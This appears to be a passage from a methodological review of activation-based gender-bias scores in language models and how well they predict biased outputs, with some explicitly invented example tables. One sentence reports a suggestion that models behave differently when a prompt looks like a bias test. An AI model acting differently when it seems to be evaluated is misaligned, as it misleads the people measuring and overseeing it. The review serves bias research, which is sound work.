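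In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) tested whether bias scores computed from hidden states depend on the choice of template. They used templates that are supposed to add no meaning, such as "This is the …". They drew 20 random sets of ten occupations, scored each set in BERT with the sentence association test SEAT, and checked whether different templates ranked the sets alike. When they used the hidden state of the special token that BERT places before every sentence, correlations between templates were often weak and sometimes negative. For example, "There is the …" and "The … is there" contain the same words, but their scores had a slight negative correlation. Results were more consistent when they used the hidden state of the word inserted into the template.

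Those correlations probably understate how well the templates work. Random sets drawn from the same list of occupations may have nearly equal bias, which would make them hard to rank even with a good measure. The same templates might give much more consistent results for the difference between "nurse" and "electrician".

Delobelle and colleagues also compared whole bias measures across five models and found that many disagreed. With five models, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be significantly different from zero, so this is weak evidence about whether the measures agree or disagree. Their abstract recommends avoiding embedding-based measures. That seems too sweeping, since their conclusion recommends using one that uses the hidden state of the word itself, alongside other tests.

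Current models are sensitive to prompts as well. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, gave six open models prompts about people's physical attributes, such as long hair. They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it contained an instruction. For each change, they measured the shift in the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they":

shift = ½ × Σ |probability with prompt 1 − probability with prompt 2|

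The shift is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two prompts lead to entirely different pronouns. It averaged about 0.5 for most models and clearly less for Llama-3.1-8B. Gao and Kreiss interpret the 0.5 average as a changed pronoun in roughly half the cases, but the same average would result if half the probability moved in every case.

Their experiment tests outputs, but a model computes the probabilities of the next token from the last token's final hidden state. If a different prompt changes those probabilities, it must also change that hidden state. Researchers who take a score at the last token should therefore repeat the measurement with several prompts.

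### Comparing cosine scores between models

*Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements for a bias score. The first, comparability, is that the score's highest and lowest possible values should be the same in every model. The second, trustworthiness, is that the score should take its "no bias" value only when every word is equally close to both genders.

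| Score | Range | Comparable | Trustworthy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WEAT association of one word | Depends on the model | No | Yes |
| WEAT effect size | −2 to 2 | Yes | No |
| Direct bias | 0 to 1 | Yes | No |

This standard of comparability is easy to meet. The effect size meets it because it has the same range in every model, but, as an earlier example showed, it doesn't reflect the strength of the associations.

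Direct bias meets both requirements if the researcher computes the gender direction from the average female and average male vectors instead of from a principal component.

### A grid of 216 scores

Instead of defending one set of choices, a researcher can compute the score for all reasonable combinations. Three layers, three pooling rules, four sets of templates, two word lists and three measures give

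3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 216 scores

Researchers should use every combination of choices to test the same question. For example, to test whether a network associates female-dominated occupations with women more strongly than it does male-dominated ones, they could use the difference in average cosine with a gender direction, the WEAT effect size, and the AUC of a gender probe that ranks the occupations. Before seeing any scores, they should exclude combinations that can't test the question, such as those that keep only the first token of a left-to-right model when pooling.

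The table shows invented results for two models. Each measure has 72 scores per model.

| Measure | Model X: median | Model X: range | Stereotypical direction in X | Model Y: median | X scores higher than Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine difference | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.15 | 68 of 72 | 0.04 | 61 of 72 |
| WEAT effect size | 1.10 | −0.40 to 1.80 | 66 of 72 | 1.30 | 25 of 72 |
| Probe AUC | 0.74 | 0.46 to 0.95 | 69 of 72 | 0.66 | 58 of 72 |

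In Model X, 203 of the 216 scores (94%) point in the stereotypical direction, so the direction of the bias hardly depends on the measurement choices. It is less clear whether X is more biased than Y, because X scores higher on the cosine difference and the probe, but Y scores higher on the effect size. The effect size doesn't measure how strong the associations are, so Y's associations may be weaker but separate the two groups of occupations with less overlap.

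The 216 scores come from the same network and overlapping sentences, so they are not independent, and the 94% does not measure statistical significance. To test the overall result, the researcher can repeatedly shuffle the occupation labels, recompute the whole grid after each shuffle, and compare the real medians with the shuffled ones.

It also helps to break the grid down by choice, comparing each measure's medians for the three layers, then for the four template sets, and so on. If the medians are similar across layers but differ across word lists, testing more word lists would be more useful than testing more layers.

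Averaging the three measures directly would be a mistake. The averages of the medians are

X: (0.06 + 1.10 + 0.74) / 3 = 0.63

Y: (0.04 + 1.30 + 0.66) / 3 = 0.67

Y has the higher average although X is higher on two of the three measures, because the effect size has much larger values than the cosine difference. The measures also have different zero points, so a network with no association would score 0, 0 and 0.5, which averages 0.17. With many models, the researcher could convert each measure to ranks before combining them, but ranks don't show how far apart the models are.

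### Averaging over templates

Within one measure, averaging does make sense, and a standard formula gives the benefit. If scores from any two templates have a correlation of r across models, the average of k templates has a reliability of

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. For ten templates with a correlation of 0.3, it gives

R = (10 × 0.3) / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 3 / 3.7 = 0.81

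This is because the variance of one template's scores has a part that all templates share (0.3) and a part specific to that template (0.7). Averaging ten templates leaves the shared part unchanged but reduces the specific part to 0.07. The shared part is then 0.3 / 0.37, or 81%, of the total. Reaching a reliability of 0.9 would take 21 such templates.

The formula assumes that the parts peculiar to each measurement are independent and about equally large. Scores from ten small variations on "This is a nurse" would correlate highly with one another and appear very reliable, but a different kind of sentence might still give a different score.

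Cronbach's alpha, the usual statistic for internal consistency, gives the same result as this formula when all items have equal variance. It can therefore be high even when the items agree only weakly. Du and colleagues treated an alpha of 0.7 as acceptable for lists of eight words, which requires an average correlation of only about 0.23 between the words.

### Reliable scores of the wrong thing

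Averaging keeps whatever the templates share, including confounds. Suppose two thirds of the shared variance in the example comes from how often the gendered words appear in each model's training text, and one third comes from the model's associations between gender and occupation. The average of ten templates would still have a reliability of 0.81, but the associations would account for 0.1 / 0.37, or 27%, of its variance. Adding more templates could raise this to 33% at most.

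Van der Wal warns against pursuing consistency for its own sake, since a test made of identical items would be perfectly consistent. Problems with reliability and validity (whether a score measures what it is supposed to) also need different fixes. An unreliable score may need only more templates, while a score that reliably measures word frequency instead of gender bias needs different inputs or a different measure.

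### Fixing the choices in advance

A grid also gives a researcher 216 chances to find a large score by luck. If there were no real effect and the scores were independent with a standard deviation of 1, the largest would average about 2.8. The scores in a real grid overlap, so the largest would usually be smaller, but reporting it alone would still be misleading.

The simplest protection is to write down the main combination, the rest of the grid and the reasons for any exclusions before computing the scores. Researchers can try things out first on other sentences, or on a model that isn't part of the study. A public, dated plan lets readers check that the researchers did not choose the main result after seeing the scores.

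The plan has to include the actual words and templates. Antoniak and Mimno could not find the full word list for one of the papers they surveyed, and for several others it was unclear which lists belonged to which experiments. Reusing a published list, as seven of the 18 papers did, makes it harder to tailor the words to a desired result, but it also carries over any flaws in the list. Fixing the choices in advance doesn't make them good either, so the rest of the grid is still worth reporting.

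### When disagreement is informative

Some differences between the results of these choices are noise, and others reflect how the network works. Repeating the comparison on new sentences can show which is which. If one template set gives a higher score than another on the first batch of sentences but not on the next, the difference was probably noise. A difference that keeps recurring needs an explanation.

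Morehouse and colleagues recommend using conflicting results to learn when a bias appears. Their example is a language model that pairs male names with "surgeon" and female names with "nurse", but gives equally good résumés from men and women the same score. Averaging those two results would produce a moderate bias score that describes neither situation. Similarly, activations might show a gender association at the word "nurse" but not at the end of a long résumé. Other information might outweigh the association by then, which a researcher could test by shortening the résumé step by step.

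The shifts Gao and Kreiss found also look systematic. Across models, prompts that resembled a bias test made "they" more likely and "he" less likely, whereas noise would have shifted different models in different directions. Gao and Kreiss suggest that models may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Part of the effect could also arise simply because asking for "the gendered pronoun" that comes to mind is a different question from asking for "the word". The two prompts are therefore not parallel forms of one test, so a difference between their scores does not show that the measurement is unreliable.

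## Testing whether the score predicts biased behaviour

An activation score can exceed chance and stay stable across templates yet have no connection to how a model treats people. Under van der Wal's definition, a property of the activations counts as bias only if it shows up in unfair treatment or helps predict it, so researchers have to compare the score with the model's behaviour. The first large comparisons, published between 2020 and 2022, mostly found weak relationships or none, but several later ones found strong relationships in particular settings. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in what the researchers compared.

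### Three kinds of validity

Convergent validity means that a score agrees with other measures of the same thing. For example, Marin-Llobet and colleagues scored pictures of people of unclear gender with a probe, and also by checking whether the hidden states of image patches lay closer to words like "mother" or "father". The two scores correlated at 0.52, so they overlap but are far from interchangeable.

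A score has divergent validity if it does not respond to things it should ignore. When Valentini and colleagues shuffled all the text, the cosine score still placed frequent words on the male side, so it lacks divergent validity.

A score has predictive validity if it predicts something outside the test, as an entrance exam should predict students' later grades. For an activation score, the outcome might be a gap in interview recommendations between women and men. But if both the score and the recommendations depended on how common a name is, the score would predict the gap without measuring gender bias. The other two checks are therefore still needed even when the score predicts well.

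Papers on this topic usually call measures of a model's internals "intrinsic" and measures of its behaviour "extrinsic". The "intrinsic" measures often include scores computed from output probabilities rather than activations.

### The first comparisons

Much early work on reducing bias assumed that lowering a WEAT score would make the applications built on the embeddings fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this assumption with static word embeddings from two algorithms, word2vec and fastText. They strengthened or weakened the bias in the embeddings by removing some sentences from the training text, such as those that paired "she" with "housekeeper", or by moving word vectors closer together or further apart after training.

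They then built each set of embeddings into a complete system and measured how unevenly the system performed. One system worked out whom a pronoun refers to, and they measured how much better it did on WinoBias sentences that fit gender stereotypes than on sentences that do not. Another detected hate speech, and they measured the difference in performance between tweets aimed at men and at women. They also tested hate speech detection in Spanish.

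Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no relationship between WEAT and uneven performance that held across tasks, languages and algorithms. The pronoun task came closest, with a moderate positive correlation for word2vec but none for fastText. English hate speech detection showed no overall relationship, but this hid two opposite correlations in recall, the share of hateful tweets that the system catches. The correlation was positive when they had moved the word vectors and negative when they had altered the training text. They advised researchers to measure bias in applications directly.

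*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared 19 models, including BERT and GPT-2. The only activation score it used was CEAT, which measures associations in natural sentences. For gender, CEAT's correlations with four measures of toxicity and sentiment in the models' outputs were −0.12, −0.12, 0.21 and −0.03.

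CEAT normally uses pleasant and unpleasant words. When Cao and colleagues replaced these with toxic and non-toxic ones, its correlation with the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91. They had excluded models unsuited to generating text, which left only about 12, so one unusual model could have a large effect on that figure. The correlation with the sentiment of generated text fell from −0.03 to −0.46.

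Their method also discarded the direction of bias, because it correlated the variance of each score across groups. With two genders, a model that writes more toxic text about women can have the same variance as one that writes more toxic text about men. Two measures could therefore correlate even if one showed bias against women and the other showed bias against men.

### Measuring the same bias on both sides

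The WEAT lists in the first study linked gender with careers and family, mathematics and the arts, or science and the arts, whereas the pronoun task concerned occupations such as physician and secretary. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) asked whether this mismatch explained the weak correlations. They repeated the English experiments with 45 versions of the embeddings, then recomputed WEAT with words from the output tests. The table gives the range of rank correlations between WEAT scores and gender gaps in each task.

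| Words used for WEAT | Pronoun task | Hate speech detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original lists | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Words from the output test | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.14 to 0.33 |

Matching the words mattered for the pronoun task, but Katô and Miyao also changed which words they used to strengthen or weaken the bias. In the matched experiment, they moved words like "physician" towards or away from "he", measured that association, and gave the same vectors to a system that had to link "he" to a physician. A high correlation shows that changes in this association affect the system. It is weaker evidence that WEAT would correctly rank embeddings that differ for other reasons, such as their training text. Katô and Miyao also warn that embeddings with a WEAT score of 0 still produced a performance gap of around 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

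Matching made little difference for hate speech. The researchers suggest this is because a hateful word does not by itself make a tweet hateful. Models that process whole tweets or résumés depend on much more than the position of single words.

### Extractable gender as a predictor

*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) compared versions of a single model, RoBERTa, some trained on ordinary data and others on data altered to reduce bias. One task was again to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and the other was to predict a person's occupation from a biography. The activation scores were CEAT and compression, which measures how easily a probe can extract gender. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar later used compression on biographies.

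The table gives R², the share of the variation in expressed bias that a straight-line fit to the activation score accounts for. Bias in the occupation task is the sum across occupations of the difference between how often the model correctly identifies women and how often it correctly identifies men.

| Expressed bias | Compression | CEAT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pronoun task | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Occupation task | 0.05 | 0.02 |
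| Occupation task, after retraining the last step | 0.45 | 0.04 |

Compression predicted biased behaviour much better than CEAT, but the comparison was uneven because Orgad and colleagues computed compression on the data they used to test the outputs, and CEAT on unrelated text. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that the correlation for compression disappeared (R² = 0.025) when the probe used WinoBias sentences instead of the task's own data. Compression's advantage therefore depended on the data as well as on the measure.

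The probes in the two tasks also predicted different things. In the pronoun task, the probe predicted the stereotypical gender of an occupation word after the researchers had masked the pronouns, so it measured an encoded association between occupations and gender. In the occupation task, it predicted the gender of the person in the biography, which a model can encode without any bias. This may be one reason compression tracked expressed bias so much better in the pronoun task.

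The last row of the table comes from an experiment on whether hidden bias can return. Orgad and colleagues discarded biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of women and men, then trained the model on the rest. The correlation between the model's accuracy gaps and the share of women in each occupation fell from 0.76 to 0.32, while compression fell only from 4.12 to 3.57. When they froze the hidden states and retrained only the final classification step on the original, unbalanced data, the correlation rose back to 0.70. The hidden states still contained the information the classifier needed to be biased, as the small drop in compression had suggested.

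But low compression did not guarantee fairness. Removing names and gendered words from the training data cut compression to 1.70, yet the same correlation was 0.71 after retraining. In another version, they left RoBERTa's parameters unchanged and trained only a classifier on balanced data, which gave a correlation of 0.15. A score computed from those hidden states could not have detected the improvement, because the hidden states had not changed.

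### The same prompts for activations and outputs

Bouchouchi and colleagues matched the score and the behaviour test more closely by using identical prompts for both. They tested three chat models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, with 14 professions and 16 sports. The controls were 12 months, 11 languages, 10 diseases and 11 colours. Each item appeared in six neutral prompts, such as "My friend loves boxing" and "A person I met has asthma".

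For each item and layer, they averaged the position of the last hidden state along the gender direction over the six prompts. To measure how strongly a whole group of items, such as professions, differed by gender, they calculated

spread = standard deviation of the items' positions / average length of the hidden states

The division makes layers comparable, since hidden states tend to be longer in later layers.

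On the output side, each item had an expressed bias b between −1 and 1, from the 60 texts described at the start. They combined these scores into a polarisation score for the group:

polarisation = average of |b − μ| / (1 + |μ|), where μ is the average of b over all items in the group

If nurse scores 0.9, librarian 0.5, programmer −0.5 and electrician −0.9, then μ is 0 and the polarisation is 0.7. A model that writes "he" about everyone has a polarisation of 0, because the score measures only differences between items, not a default they all share.

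Activations for professions and sports were clearly more spread out than those for the controls, which varied about as much as they did along random directions. The rank correlation between position and expressed bias was high for professions and sports from the earliest layers, and near zero for the controls. The small spread among the controls is good evidence of divergent validity. Their near-zero correlations are weaker evidence, because the models expressed so little gender bias about diseases or months that the rankings of these items mostly reflect noise.

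A high correlation across only 14 professions is imprecise. A rank correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% interval from roughly 0.45 to 0.94. The list also includes many strongly stereotyped jobs, such as secretary and butcher, which makes it easier to rank than a random selection. Labour statistics might predict the ranking about as well, in which case the activations would add little.

### After fine-tuning

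Bouchouchi and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on more than 12,000 examples from datasets about bias. In Llama, this cut the expressed bias for electrician from −0.90 to −0.17. The positions of professions along the gender direction moved somewhat closer together but stayed in much the same order. Ranking professions by the fine-tuned model's activations still gave about the same order as ranking them by the original model's outputs.

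Prompting could bring the bias back after fine-tuning. With an instruction that invited stereotypes, Llama's polarisation for professions was 0.39, compared with 0.44 before fine-tuning. This shows that fine-tuning had not removed the stereotypes from the model, but it is poor evidence of how the model would behave without such an instruction.

Two more ordinary tasks provide better evidence. When Llama wrote short reading exercises for people learning English, fine-tuning reduced polarisation from 0.28 to 0.08. When it wrote bedtime stories about the same professions, fine-tuning did not reduce expressed bias. The gender associations remained in the activations in both cases, so they were a useful sign that bias could reappear, but they did not show in which task it would.

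### First names and predicted occupations

An and colleagues tested whether the gender a model associates with a first name helps predict unfair mistakes. They inserted the same 470 names into 270 biographies for each of 28 occupations and asked the four models to name the occupation. For each occupation, they calculated two correlations. The expressed correlation is between how female a name is in US records and how often the model gets the occupation right. The internal correlation is between the name's position on a gender direction and the probability the model gives to the right occupation.

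| Occupation (Llama-3.1-8B) | Expressed | Internal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dietitian | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Nurse | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Professor | 0.04 | −0.50 |
| Accountant | −0.10 | −0.42 |
| Pastor | −0.55 | −0.65 |

Across all 28 occupations, the two columns had a rank correlation of 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral-7B. But the internal measure almost entirely missed the bias for nurses and gave false alarms for accountants. Some false alarms may occur because a lower probability for "accountant" doesn't always change the model's answer. An and colleagues conclude that it is still difficult to detect bias reliably from these positions.

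Even 0.61 probably overstates what activations alone can predict, because the internal measure uses the model's output probabilities on the same biographies that determine the expressed measure. Someone who has those probabilities can measure the bias directly.

### Stereotypes about women

*Investigating How LLMs Propagate Female Stereotypes* (Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem, 2026) compared embeddings and outputs for seven categories of stereotypes about women. The correlation between embeddings and outputs was 0.55 (p = 0.0008) in LLaMA-2-7b-Chat and 0.39 (p = 0.054) in BERT. In LLaMA-2 without chat training, the pattern was inconsistent.

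The evidence that chat training goes with closer agreement between embeddings and outputs is thin. The p-values imply only about 34 items for the chat model and 25 for BERT, so the difference between correlations of 0.55 and 0.39 could easily be due to chance. The output tests also differed, since BERT filled in missing words and the LLaMA models continued stories. A correlation of 0.55 means that the embeddings account for about 30% of the variation in the outputs.

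### When models default to male

Marin-Llobet and colleagues used ambiguous pictures of 15 occupations, and the mismatch they found for babysitters also appeared in others. The activations for hairdressers leaned female in the middle layers, but when asked to guess, the four models answered "male" for 88% to 97% of the pictures. Florists followed the same pattern. No occupation had male-leaning activations and mostly female answers.

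The mismatch depends partly on the layer. For these occupations, the female lean was strongest in the middle of the network and fell sharply towards the end, where in several cases it became a male lean. A score from the last layer would have agreed better with the answers, but it would have missed the association that a system using the middle layers might pick up.

This result only partly conflicts with that of Bouchouchi and colleagues. Marin-Llobet and colleagues compared whether each occupation leaned female or male, whereas a rank correlation uses only the order of the occupations. Qwen2-VL answered "female" for 88% of make-up artists, 67% of nurses, 15% of florists and no firefighters. In the activations, make-up artists and nurses also leaned female, florists leaned female less strongly, and firefighters leaned male. A general preference for "male" can therefore reverse many answers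 while leaving the order largely intact. The polarisation score would not reflect such a preference either.

In a small experiment, Marin-Llobet and colleagues matched ambiguous pictures to the clearly gendered pictures with the closest internal vectors. For florists and preschool teachers, about 70% to 80% of the matches were women, even though the models mostly guessed "male" for florists. An image search tool might therefore reproduce the vectors' association with women rather than the models' tendency to answer "male". The evidence is preliminary because the reference pictures showed women indoors and men outdoors, so the matches may partly reflect scenery.

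### Comparing items or comparing models

Two invented models show how studies can find both a strong relationship and none at all:

| Model | Nurse: position | Electrician: position | Nurse: expressed bias | Electrician: expressed bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 3 | −3 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Y | 4 | −4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Within each model, the occupation that scores further towards female also has the more female outputs. The relationship reverses between the models, because Y has the larger gap in its activations but the smaller gap in its outputs. Fine-tuning can cause this by making a model's writing more neutral without changing the order of its associations.

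Goldfarb-Tarrant et al. and Cao et al. compared whole sets of embeddings or whole models, while Bouchouchi et al. found a strong correlation across professions within one model. That correlation supports predictions about which professions a given model will treat as female, but not about which of two models is more biased. It therefore does not contradict the earlier results, although Bouchouchi et al. present it as a contrast.

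This cannot be the whole explanation, because Katô and Miyao found high correlations between sets of embeddings once they matched the words. The task also seems to matter, because linking a pronoun to an occupation uses almost exactly the association that the score measures, while detecting hate speech or choosing job candidates depends on many other things.

### Removing the gender direction

A correlation cannot show that a model uses the gender information in its activations, so Bouchouchi and colleagues removed the gender direction from every hidden state while the model wrote, with the same subtraction that researchers use on word vectors. Polarisation for professions fell from 0.44 to 0.08 in Llama, and from 0.39 to 0.11 in the fine-tuned model with the instruction that invited stereotypes. Something along this direction therefore affects how the model writes about professions.

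It is less clear that the model lost only its stereotypes. Polarisation would be zero if the model wrote "he" and "she" equally often about every profession, if it stopped mentioning gender at all, or if it wrote "he" about everyone. Only the first would be a good result for someone who wants varied characters in stories. Veloso and Schütze found circuits that handled both stereotyped and stated gender, so it is quite possible that removing stereotypes also damages the model's handling of stated gender. One check would be to see whether the altered model still continues "My sister is a nurse and" with "she".

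The subtraction can also push activations to unusual values. Suppose sentences about women average 7 along the direction and sentences about men average 5. Setting the value to 0 for every sentence removes the difference, but the network does not normally produce values near 0 there. A change in the outputs could then come from the unusual value, the missing gender information, or both. Removing random directions for comparison would help distinguish these explanations only if the activations were also far from 0 along those directions.

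Marin-Llobet and colleagues removed a gender direction from the image tokens in one middle layer of Qwen2-VL. The share of nurses the model labelled "female" fell from 65% to 30%. For preschool teachers it fell from 60% to 40%, and for firefighters it stayed at 0%. Each occupation had 20 pictures, so the change for nurses is seven pictures. The answers for nurses moved past an even split towards the model's male default, so removing gender information from a network is not the same as making it neutral.

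They also did the opposite, adding a female direction in the middle layers. For three occupations with mostly male answers, the share of "female" answers rose from about 22% to 100%, while a random vector of the same size changed it by only a few percentage points. This is good evidence that the direction can control the answer, but weaker evidence that the model normally uses it to that extent, since adding a large enough vector can produce an answer the model would never otherwise give.

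### Hiring decisions

The most practical test of this kind uses job applications. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in signals of race or gender. With simple prompts that warned against discrimination, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. They grew to as much as 12 percentage points when the researchers added details such as the company's name and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. These gaps favoured women over men and Black candidates over White ones, and were generally smaller for gender than for race.

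In four open models, they calculated directions for race and gender from a separate set of artificial examples. Instead of setting the position along each direction to 0, they moved it to the midpoint between the two groups:

h′ = h − (h·u − m)u

Here h is the hidden state, u is the direction scaled to length 1, and m is the midpoint. In the example above, every sentence would move to 6, a value the network could normally produce. This matters because setting the position to 0 severely damaged the Gemma-3 models. The midpoint method kept all gaps below 2.5 percentage points. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point in two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the two Gemma-3 models.

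These results are stronger than those for short prompts because the directions came from artificial examples and still worked on real résumés. However, Karvonen and Marks edited race and gender together, so the results do not isolate the effect of the gender direction. They also did not test whether an activation score could have predicted the gaps. The mere presence of gender information would probably have predicted them poorly, since the models presumably encoded the candidates' gender in the simple prompts too. A score based on occupational stereotypes might also have failed to predict a preference for women in information technology, the field of the real résumés.

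### What each design supports

| Design | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing models or sets of embeddings | A lower score goes with less expressed bias in this task | Which occupations or people the bias affects |
| Comparing versions of one model | A change in training reached the hidden states, or only the last step | Whether the same score works for other models |
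| Comparing items within one model | The model treats some occupations or names as more female than others | Whether this model is more biased than another |
| Changing activations along a direction | Information along the direction can affect this output | Whether the change removed a stereotype, all gender information or something else |

The first design is the relevant one for someone choosing between models for a hiring tool. A convincing test would fix the method for calculating the score in advance, compute the score for a dozen or more models on one set of résumés, and check how well it predicts gaps in interview rates on another set. It should also compare the score with a short test of outputs, such as asking each model about a few hundred résumés. If the short test predicts the gaps just as well, the activation score adds nothing to the choice. The score would be most useful if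 it predicted gaps that the short test missed, such as those that appeared only after Karvonen and Marks added the company details.
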